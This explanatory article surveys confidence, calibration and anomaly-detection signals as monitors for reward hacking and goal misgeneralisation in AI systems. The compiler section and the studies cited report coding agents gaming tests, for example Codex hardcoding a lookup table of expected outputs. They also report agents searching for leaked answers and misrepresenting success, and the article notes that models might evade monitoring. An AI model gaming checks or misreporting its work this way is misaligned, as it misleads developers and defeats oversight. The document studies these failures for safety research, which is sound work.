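# Confidence and anomaly signals from learned models as detectors of unintended objectives and gaming

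## What the signals are and what they are meant to catch

Many machine-learning systems produce a signal of how far to trust each output. An image classifier attaches a probability to its label, and a separate program can measure how much a new photograph differs from the training photographs. People and automatic fail-safes act on these signals. For example, a person reviews an image when the label's probability is low, and a robot stops when its input is too unlike its training data. The signals serve mainly to guard against mistakes and unfamiliar inputs. AI safety researchers have also proposed them for the harder task of detecting a model that pursues an objective its designers did not intend, or that exploits a flaw in the measure used to score it.

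### A compiler that recognises its tests

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it write files, run programs and read the results. Suppose a developer asks one for a C compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions. The developer supplies a specification and a set of tests, and tells the agent to make the tests pass. The agent writes a program that recognises each test and prints the answer the test expects. The tests pass, but the program is useless on any other C code.

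*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, each with one set of tests they could see and run and another that was hidden. The hidden tests combined features that the visible tests checked one at a time, and added no new requirements. On the compiler task, OpenAI's coding agent Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, a real compiler already on the machine, and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The program it wrote computed a fingerprint of the input, looked it up in the table and emitted code that printed the stored answer. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent selected programs by their score on the visible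 tests, so it chose the table over the genuine compiler.

Smaller versions of the trick have several names. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) calls it special-casing and gives the example of a prime-number checker with an extra line for the number 7, added to pass a deliberately wrong test in which 7 is not prime. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists it as visible-test overfitting, which covers code that branches on file names, sample inputs or expected strings.

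How often agents cheat this way depends heavily on the model and the task. Zhong and colleagues altered tests to contradict the written specification, so that a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, passed 76% of one set of such tasks from real software projects, but only 2.9% of a comparable set of short algorithmic problems. Newer models seem to behave better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that its rate of successful cheating in training environments is at or near the lowest of any recent model. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, describes a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But the behaviour persists. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, built an environment from which the answers could not leak, and nearly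 every model tested still searched for them in the project's history or elsewhere on the disk, mostly on the hardest problems. In ordinary use, Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 coding sessions.

When the agent saved its table, its test results were almost perfect, so they gave no sign of a problem. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern across models: visible scores were near the maximum for strong and weak models alike, while hidden scores varied widely. A developer who read the code would probably have spotted the table, but agents write more code than developers can review, which is why developers rely on tests. If asked how confident it was that the tests would pass, the agent could accurately have said "almost certain." A program that scores how unusual code is might flag a compiler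 with no parser, unless its examples of normal code included many similar tables. A second model reading the agent's working notes might find the plan there. How useful a signal is depends on what information it carries about the compiler the developer wanted, beyond the tests the agent was trying to pass.

### Signals, monitors and thresholds

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. In the example, the language model is the learned component, while GCC and the program that runs the tests are ordinary software. A monitor is anything that reads a signal while the system runs and decides whether to raise an alarm. It can be a short script or a person watching a screen.

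A confidence signal is a model's estimate, given as a number or a statement, of how likely its output is to be right. That probability can depend heavily on what "right" means, which the definition leaves open. In the case of the lookup table, "the tests will pass" and "this is a working compiler" should get very different probabilities. A model can estimate one accurately without having been asked about the other.

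An anomaly score measures how far an input, a behaviour or an internal state lies from a reference set that somebody has chosen to count as normal, often the training data. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source than the training data, and a high score is evidence, though not proof, that it does. The score depends on the choice of reference set as much as on the formula for distance. For example, the lookup table would look bizarre compared with programs by careful human engineers, but it might look normal compared with programs from the agent's own training runs if similar tables had earned reward there.

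Both signals vary by degree, so the monitor needs a threshold for raising an alarm. It raises one when the anomaly score is above the threshold or when confidence is below it. A more sensitive threshold catches more bad cases but also flags more good ones. The right setting depends on how disruptive an alarm is, which differs greatly between a monitor that prompts a developer to glance at a file and one that halts a vehicle.

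### Misses and false alarms

Imagine a monitor that watches 1,000 sessions of the coding agent. The counts are invented, and serve only to fix the terms.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent gamed the tests | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Agent solved the problem | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags, here 70 out of 100, or 70%. The miss rate is the share of bad cases that it does not flag, here 30%, so the two rates always sum to 100%. The false-alarm rate is the share of good cases that it flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are bad, here 10%, and it strongly affects how many of the alarms are real.

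These rates apply to a single threshold. To compare signals without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. The area equals the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random good one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose two gamed sessions have anomaly scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest sessions have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The gamed session scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one gamed and one honest session, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

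A signal with a high AUROC can still have a serious weakness. If a signal ranks 90 of 100 gamed sessions above every honest session and the other ten below every honest session, its AUROC is 0.9, but no threshold catches those ten without flagging every honest session. If those ten are the sessions in which the agent hid its gaming best, the high AUROC comes entirely from the easier cases.

Filling in such a table also requires knowing which sessions were bad. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, points out that human inspection and judgement by another model can both be unreliable, and instead plants exploits in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses them. Zhong and colleagues get their labels from contradictory tests, which no honest solution can pass, and Zhao and colleagues get theirs from the hidden tests. Each method labels only the gaming it was built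 to expose. False alarms are also hard to count. When Zhong and colleagues ran monitors on sessions from ordinary, unaltered benchmarks and read some of the flagged ones by hand, most of those they read were real cheating, so the share of flagged sessions was only an upper bound on the false-alarm rate.

### Gaming, misgeneralised goals and plain mistakes

A proxy is a measure that designers use to train or score a model in place of what they want. For example, the visible tests are a proxy for a working compiler. Gaming, or reward hacking, is scoring well on the proxy while failing the intended task.

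Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. Their setting is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if one policy can do better than another by the proxy and worse by the true reward. Write J₁(π) for the total reward that policy π earns on average under the proxy, and J₂(π) for the total under the true reward. The pair is hackable, relative to a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

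J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The compiler run fits this pattern, with the two programs in place of the two policies. The genuine compiler scores 0.53 on the visible tests and 0.43 on the hidden ones. The table scores 0.97 on the visible tests and 0 on the hidden ones, so a monitor that used only the visible score would rank it first. The hidden tests are not conclusive either, since they are a finite set and an agent that saw them could game them.

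Skalse and colleagues show how easily a reasonable proxy reward can go wrong, using a household robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, the robot scores higher by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would be better off with the two clean rooms. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, it still ignores the kitchen, but the robot can no longer raise its score in a way that leaves the owner worse off, so the proxy and the true reward form an unhackable pair. However, once the set of policies includes every way of choosing actions at random, a pair is unhackable only if both rewards rank all policies alike or one of them is constant. Finite sets of policies always allow some less trivial unhackable pair.

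The definition is deliberately strict. It describes a pair of measures and establishes that gaming is possible, but a particular model may never do it. A monitor has to determine whether one model is gaming on one occasion.

Goal misgeneralisation is a different failure, in which a model keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defined it for agents that learn from reward, such as one that was supposed to collect a coin but learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin usually was. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the definition to any learning system and added the condition that the model must be capable of the intended task in the new situation. Its behaviour there must fit some other goal and not the intended one, where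 "fit" means only that an observer can describe the behaviour as performing that task well and implies nothing about desires inside the model.

Unintended objectives differ from gaming in the quality of the feedback. Suppose the coding agent's training tests had been so thorough that only real solutions passed, making the designers' measure sound. The agent could still have learned "make the visible tests pass" instead of "solve the problem", because both objectives led to the same behavior in training. When it is given incomplete tests in deployment, it writes a lookup table of the expected outputs. In gaming, the measure itself is flawed, and the model may earn reward for exploiting the flaw from the start of training.

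An agent can also make a plain error, such as mishandling operator precedence when it tries to write a compiler and failing some tests as a result. Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the model remains competent in the new situation, so a model that breaks down or acts at random has only failed to generalise.

Real cases do not always fit a single category. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a faulty measure and a misgeneralised goal can occur together. This may be true of Gui's agents, which Gui argues learned to hunt for answers in training environments that leaked them and kept doing so in one that did not. Gaming can also be hard to separate from plain error. On a database task in *SpecBench*, agents often wrote a separate routine for each query feature. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden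 ones, because the routines could not work together. Zhao and colleagues do not regard this as deliberate, yet the scores follow the same pattern as those of the lookup table. They measure gaming by subtracting the hidden pass rate from the visible one, which gives 65 percentage points for the database and 97 for the table. Deliberate exploits were rare in their data and failures like the database program's were much more common, so a monitor that looks for signs of cheating would miss much of what their measure counts.

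### The 2021 proposal

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) contains a prominent early statement of the idea that anomaly signals could catch gaming. Its research agenda has four parts: robustness (withstanding hazards), monitoring (identifying hazards), alignment (steering systems towards the right objectives) and systemic safety (dealing with the surroundings in which people deploy systems).

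The scheme draws on a risk analysis by Hendrycks and colleagues, who treat risk as a product of three factors: how prevalent a hazard (something that could cause harm) is, how much people are exposed to it, and how vulnerable they are to it. In their example of a wet floor, a fan that dries the floor reduces the hazard, a warning sign reduces exposure, and a young adult who slips is less vulnerable than an elderly person. Monitoring, like the sign, reduces exposure. For the coding agent, the hazard is the tendency to write lookup tables, and exposure is how often such a table ends up in software that people rely on. A monitor does not change the tendency. It can only keep a table out of that software, and only if it detects the table and somebody acts on the alarm.

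Hendrycks and colleagues want anomaly detectors to warn operators and trigger fail-safes. They argue that these detectors need high recall and a low false-alarm rate, because operators who receive too many false alarms stop responding. They want confidence signals to help people judge when to trust a model and when to override it. They say anomaly detectors could also help to spot deception, watch an agent for unexpected activity and determine when to stop it, and they write in the paper's conclusion that anomaly detection "helps with detecting proxy gaming".

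That sentence is a proposal. The paper does not test a detector on a model that games its proxy, so it gives no detection or false-alarm rate for the task. It does give reasons for caution, since detectors for large-scale images still could not reliably recognise random noise as anomalous, and models were often overconfident. The paper also warns that advanced models might learn to evade monitoring, and cites simulated organisms that evolved to "play dead" while under observation.

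One of the paper's examples of gaming is a boat in a racing game that scored highly by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats. Anyone watching would call that strange, which is why the proposal is intuitive. But they would be judging the boat by how a race should go, and a monitor has that standard only if somebody supplies it. By the end of training, collisions and fire may have been normal for that boat.

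### The candidate signals

Six sorts of signal have some claim to the job:

- A model's confidence, as a probability attached to its output or as an answer to the question of how sure it is.
- The distance between an input and the training data.
- Uncertainty about the reward, such as disagreement among several learned estimates of how good an output is.
- The distance between a model's behaviour and that of a trusted policy, meaning a model whose behaviour people have checked and found acceptable.
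- Patterns in a model's internal activity, which a probe, a small classifier trained on that activity, can pick out.
- Reports of gaming, either from the model itself or from a second model that reads what it did.

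## Confidence: how a model states how likely it is to be right

Most confidence signals start as a probability that the model computes along with its output. Researchers worked out the basic methods on image classifiers. Language models compute probabilities the same way, one word fragment at a time, and can also generate a confidence estimate as text.

### Probabilities from scores

A classifier computes a score for each of its possible labels. These scores, called logits, can be any positive or negative numbers. The softmax function turns K logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities that sum to one:

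p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)].

The classifier outputs the label with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Suppose a photograph gets logits of 4 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "fox". Their exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 58.3, so the probability of "cat" is 54.6/58.3, or about 0.94.

Dividing every logit by 2 before applying the softmax changes the logits to 2, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities to 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. "Cat" still has the highest probability, but the classifier's confidence has dropped by 20 percentage points, although the photograph and the network are the same. Researchers call the divisor the temperature. Since a designer can set it to any positive number, a softmax output of 0.94 does not on its own mean a 94% chance of being right.

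Entropy summarises all the probabilities instead of only the largest:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K).

Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K for K labels, when all labels are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the photograph's entropy is 0.27 at a temperature of 1 and 0.75 at a temperature of 2, out of a maximum of 1.10. Entropy can distinguish predictions that have the same top probability. If "cat" has 0.5, for instance, entropy is higher when "dog" and "fox" share the rest than when "dog" has all of it. The difference is often small in practice. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a measure closely related to entropy gave results highly correlated with those of the top probability.

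### Disagreement between networks

Networks that start from different random weights can learn different rules from the same data, and where they differ, at least one of them is wrong. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed training several networks separately, five by default, and averaging their probabilities. For M networks, the ensemble's probability of label y given input x is

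p_E(y|x) = [p₁(y|x) + … + p_M(y|x)] / M.

Low confidence in this average can have two causes. Suppose two networks choose between two labels. If both give each label 50%, the average is 50%. If one network gives the first label 90% and the other gives it 10%, the average is also 50%. To tell these cases apart, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues add up how far each network's probabilities lie from the average, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of difference between two distributions:

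D(x) = Σ_m Σ_y p_m(y|x) log [p_m(y|x) / p_E(y|x)].

D is zero for the two networks that agree and 0.74 for the two that disagree. Agreement on 50% suggests that the input itself is ambiguous, while disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine the answer.

Monte Carlo dropout is a version of this method that needs only one network. Dropout is a training method that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step. In Monte Carlo dropout, this continues after training. The network processes the same input several times with different units off, and the system averages the results. The signal was weaker than an ensemble's in tests by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, who trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them letters. Entropy on the letters rose much faster when they added networks to the ensemble than when they added the same number of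 dropout passes, and dropout still classified some letters as digits with near certainty.

Agreement can also mislead, because networks trained on the same data can share a mistake. The ensemble agreed most about the letter "I", which looks like a 1. Ensembles of reward models, which estimate how good an output is, can have the same problem.

### Calibration

A confidence signal is calibrated if its numbers match how often the model is right. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a weather model: if it is perfectly calibrated, it rains on 70% of the occasions when the model predicts a "70% chance of rain". Write Ŷ for the model's answer, Y for the correct answer and P̂ for the confidence. Perfect calibration means that

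P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1.

Nobody can check this exactly with a finite number of answers, so researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m|/n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|,

where n is the number of answers and |B_m| is the number in bin m. Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It has 90% confidence in 60 of them and gets 45 right, which is 75%. It has 60% confidence in the other 40 and gets 24 right, which is 60%. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.09. The result depends somewhat on how many bins the researcher chooses.

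Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, showed that image classifiers had become more accurate but worse calibrated. A 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, compared with 4.9% for a much older, less accurate 5-layer network. Their explanation is that the training loss rewards a high probability on the correct label, so a large network that already classifies almost every training image correctly can still lower its loss by becoming more confident. In one training run, this late phase cut the test error from 29% to 27% while making the probabilities worse.

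To correct the probabilities, Guo and colleagues held back some labelled images, chose the single temperature that made the probabilities fit those labels best, and applied it to all later images. The 110-layer network's ECE fell from 16.5% to 1.3%, and none of its answers changed. The method assumes that later images come from the same source as the held-back ones.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

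A monitor also needs confidence to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which AUROC measures. A signal can rank answers this way without being calibrated, and vice versa.

Hendrycks and Gimpel found that a classifier's confidence, measured as its top softmax probability, ranked its answers well but was poorly calibrated. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories, confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.93, but the wrong answers still had an average confidence of 80%. Someone who took these probabilities literally would trust most of the errors, but a monitor could catch many of them by flagging answers whose confidence falls below a suitably high threshold.

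Conversely, a model that is right 35% of the time and always states 35% is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence is useless for picking out errors. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, where they asked a real coding agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, to estimate whether proposed code changes would work. Rescaling with a simple curve reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01 but kept the estimates in the same order, so their AUROC was still only 0.58.

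*CALIBER* (2026) trains language models to state confidence before and after reasoning. It warns that methods that improve only one of the two measures can degrade the other. For a monitor looking for bad outputs, good ranking is harder to achieve than good calibration, because rescaling can repair calibration but cannot add information about which outputs are wrong.

### Abstaining below a threshold

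The most direct use of confidence is to withhold an answer when confidence is low and pass the case to a person or another system. Guo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that relies more on its other sensors when its camera network cannot confidently predict whether there is an obstacle ahead.

Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and error is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose a model gives five answers with confidences of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, and the answers at 0.8 and 0.5 are wrong.

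| Lowest confidence accepted | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Coverage | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 4 | 1 | 80% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0 | 40% | 0% |

The error-coverage curve plots error against coverage for every threshold. Error falls as coverage shrinks if the signal is useful, but barely falls if the AUROC is near 0.5, because the model then discards right and wrong answers at roughly the same rate. The curve depends only on the order of the confidences, so rescaling them without changing their order has no effect on it. Calibration helps in choosing a threshold because it lets the operator predict how many of the accepted answers will be wrong.

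Abstaining when confidence is low does not prevent errors made with high confidence. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues plotted accuracy against the confidence threshold for digit classifiers on a mixture of digits and letters, where every answer about a letter was wrong. With Monte Carlo dropout, accuracy stayed low even at high thresholds, while ensembles did significantly better. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude that designers of vehicles and robots cannot use a network's raw output scores to detect failures, because the network can be wrong with high confidence.

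### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction gives a set of labels instead of one label, and guarantees how often the set contains the correct one. A small set means the model is confident, and a large set means it is unsure. The simplest version has four steps:

1. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, such as 10%, and hold back n labelled examples that the model did not train on.
2. For each example, compute a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A high score means the model did badly.
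3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new input, include every label whose probability is at least 1 − q.

With 99 examples and α = 10%, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so q is the 90th lowest score. If q is 0.85, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.15. For the photograph with probabilities of 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10, the set is "cat" and "dog".

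The guarantee is that

P(the set contains the correct label) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong, although a poor model will produce large sets. It requires the held-back examples and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The new example's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when ranked with the 99 old scores, so it falls within the lowest 90 at least 90% of the time.

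This guarantee is an average over all inputs and over random choices of the held-back examples. A 90% guarantee can mean 95% success on common inputs and 50% on rare ones, if one input in nine is rare. The guarantee also no longer holds when the new inputs come from a different distribution. If the held-back photographs show roads in summer and the car drives in snow, the old and new examples are not exchangeable, and the correct label may be missing far more than 10% of the time.

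### Unfamiliar inputs

For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues consider calibration harder on data unlike the training data. In earlier experiments, Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its confidence averaged 91%. Its confidence on real digits was usually higher still, so it separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 0.90. Subtler changes were harder to detect. A program trained to label parts of speech in newspaper text averaged 93% confidence on blog posts, and its confidence separated blog text from newspaper text with an AUROC of only 0.61.

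Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the problem is built into a common kind of network. Most image classifiers of the time used the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. If an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, αx eventually stays in one region. From then on, for almost every x, the gaps between the top logit and the others grow linearly with α, so the softmax pushes the top probability toward 1. For instance, if scaling doubles the photograph's logits from 4, 1 and 0 to 8, 2 and 0, the top probability rises from 0.94 to 0.997.

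Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature only delays this, since a larger α cancels it. Abstaining when confidence is low does not help either, because confidence is high where it should be low. Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not apply directly to real images, which have a limited range of brightness. So they scaled up noise images until the networks were 99.9% confident, then forced the pixels back into the valid range. The four ordinary networks they tested still had more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of the resulting images.

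Training can reduce the problem for some inputs. Hein and colleagues trained networks to spread their probability evenly over all labels for noise images, including noise altered to raise the network's confidence. This cut a CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence on photographs of house numbers from 80% to 26%. But on CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs to CIFAR-10 but of other kinds of object, its average confidence was 76% with or without the extra training.

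### Confidence in language models

A language model's answer is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it chooses each one with a softmax over its vocabulary. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, sort the available signals into three groups:

- Token-based confidence comes from the probabilities of the tokens. The simplest form multiplies them together, which penalises length: 100 tokens at 0.99 each give a product of 0.37.
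- Consistency-based confidence comes from asking the same question several times. If seven of ten answers agree, confidence in that answer is 0.7.
- Stated confidence, also called verbalised confidence, comes from asking the model for a number.

Token probabilities can be misleading when a model reasons in writing before it answers. The reasoning has usually determined the answer by the time the model writes it, so the answer's tokens are almost certain whether or not the reasoning was sound. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured an ECE of 0.36 for the average token probability of a small model's answers. The same signal still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.72, the highest of any signal they tested on that task.

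Stated confidence can be measured without access to a model's internals, so it is easy to compare across companies. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, asking each question three times. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, the wording of well-known books and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a certain day. For each question, the model gave an answer and the probability that it was right. The Brier score is the average squared difference between that probability and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and on average a model gets its best score by stating its true chance of being right.

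Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored best, at 0.103 each. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored worst, at 0.367. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score a model would get by guessing among the four options and stating 25% confidence each time.

The Brier score reflects accuracy and ranking as well as calibration, so scoring worse than the guesser does not by itself show poor calibration. A model that is right half the time and always states 50% is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.25, which is worse than the guesser's score. But a perfectly calibrated model's expected score is never worse than 0.25, so Flash-Lite's 0.367 does show poor calibration. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that it was severely overconfident on the spatial and book questions. The best models were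 slightly underconfident on the supposedly unknowable questions, stating 25% although they guessed right more often than that.

Coding agents do much worse at estimating whether a whole task has succeeded. Kaddour and colleagues had three agents attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark that requires changes to several files of a real software project and uses tests to check whether the changes work. A second copy of each agent's model then read the finished code and estimated the chance that it was correct, without being able to run the tests.

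| Agent | Average estimate | Actual success rate | AUROC of the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

All three models were far too confident, and their estimates barely separated successes from failures. Seeing the finished code may have made the estimates worse, since the AUROC was slightly higher for all three models when they estimated the chance of success before any work began. With 100 tasks, though, none of the differences was statistically significant. One model gave a 45% chance beforehand because it doubted that an agent could find the exact name of a browser setting. It gave 82% after reading a plausible-looking change, which then failed.

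Asking the model to look for bugs before asking for its estimate reduced the overconfidence. For Claude, the ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.24 and the AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64. For GPT, the request lowered estimates almost equally for working and broken code, so it improved calibration but not ranking. Similarly, Claude's average estimate while an agent was still working fell from 58% a quarter of the way through the task to 17% at three quarters, but it fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed.

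### How reinforcement learning changes confidence

Developers train language models to reason by letting them attempt problems with checkable answers. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under this rule, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average while "I don't know" earns nothing, so training favours the guess. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) argues that some reported gains in reasoning partly reflect models answering confidently where they used to abstain.

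Ma and colleagues tracked the effect in Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as it trained on mathematics problems. Its average confidence on a set of competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. A version of ECE that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362. They chose this measure because ordinary ECE can fall just from the model getting more answers right.

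An experiment by Damani and colleagues shows why that distinction matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the needed paragraphs so that many questions were hard or impossible to answer from the text. With the usual reward, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% and ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37. The drop in ECE doesn't show that the model's stated confidence became more informative. With 37% of answers wrong, a model that always stated 100% confidence would also have an ECE of 0.37, and it would have the same AUROC as the trained model, 0.50. On six other sets of questions, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

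Damani and colleagues then added a penalty for inaccurate confidence. The model states a confidence q with its answer, and its reward is

R = a − (q − a)²,

where a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward works out to p² − (q − p)². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

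Another standard penalty, the logarithmic one, also favours honest probabilities, but with it a model can get a higher reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence. That answer gets a reward of 0, while an answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% gets −0.19 on average. The squared penalty avoids this problem because it can never exceed 1.

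With the squared penalty, accuracy was 62.1% and ECE fell to 0.03. On the six other sets, ECE was 0.21, about half the untrained model's but seven times the training task's. AUROC was close to 0.7 in both settings, so the stated confidence now helped distinguish correct answers from errors.

Other researchers report similar improvements. Ma and colleagues reward the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, so that each reward affects only its own part of the text. This gave an average ECE of 0.128 across five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 0.435 for the original Qwen3-8B, and accuracy was on par with ordinary training. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that after calibration training, a model gave low confidence to most of the answers it still got wrong, apparently because the training drew on a signal the model already had. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized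 Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models often start with a narrow range of stated confidences, which gives reinforcement learning little variation to learn from. Fine-tuning them first to use a wider range improved both calibration and ranking across 16 benchmarks. So overconfidence after reinforcement learning comes largely from the reward, and developers can reduce it.

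### What the number refers to

All of these methods need somebody to decide which answers count as right. Guo and colleagues used the labels in each dataset, and Kaddour and colleagues used the benchmark's tests. Damani and colleagues required an exact match with a reference answer on their question-answering task, so a correct answer in different words counted as wrong, and a calibrated model had to lower its confidence to allow for that. Somebody must also define "correct" when one language model judges another. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) proposes that a judge's scores should be calibrated too, and stay calibrated as the model under training changes.

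Let A be 1 when an output agrees with the chosen target, and let V be 1 when the output does what its designers want. Calibration means that P(A = 1 | q) = q, where q is the confidence. This does not determine P(V = 1 | q) unless the target captures what the designers want. For the coding agent's lookup table, a calibrated signal gives a confidence of 0.97 if its designers calibrated it against random visible tests, and 0 if they used random hidden tests.

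## Anomaly: how an input is judged unlike the training data

Unlike a confidence signal, an anomaly score does not require anyone to decide which answers are right. It is easy to build because the training data can serve as the reference set, but its only information about the task comes from that set and the method of comparison.

### Scores for a single input

Raw inputs are hard to compare. For example, shifting a photograph one pixel to the left changes most of its pixel values but hardly any of its content. Many methods therefore compare features, the numbers that a trained network computes in the layer just before its logits.

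Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe a common score of this kind, the Mahalanobis distance. It measures a gap relative to how widely the normal examples spread in that direction. A program runs the training data through the network, computes the average feature vector μ_c of each class c, and computes a covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary around those averages. For a new input x with features h(x), the score is the squared distance to the nearest average:

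d²(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).

Suppose a network has two uncorrelated features, and for photographs of cats both average 0, with standard deviations of 3 and 0.5. A photograph with features (3, 0) scores (3/3)² = 1, and one with features (0, 2) scores (2/0.5)² = 16. The second photograph is closer to the average in ordinary distance, but it scores higher because photographs of cats almost never vary that much in the second feature.

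The Mahalanobis distance assumes that each class forms a single oval cloud. A nearest-neighbour score avoids this assumption by measuring the distance to the closest or k-th closest training example. If the training examples of a class have values of 1, 2, 9 and 10 on some feature, a new input at 5.5 lies exactly at their average and gets a Mahalanobis distance of 0. Its nearest neighbour is 3.5 away, so the nearest-neighbour score correctly marks it as unlike the training data. But the monitor must store the training features and search them for every input.

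The energy score uses the logits instead:

E(x) = −log [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)].

An input with high energy is judged anomalous. The photograph with logits of 4, 1 and 0 has an energy of −log 58.3, or −4.07. Another image with logits of 1, −2 and −3 has the same softmax probabilities, and therefore the same confidence of 0.94, but its energy is higher, at −1.07. Energy reflects the overall size of the logits, which the softmax discards, and this helps if unfamiliar inputs activate the network only weakly.

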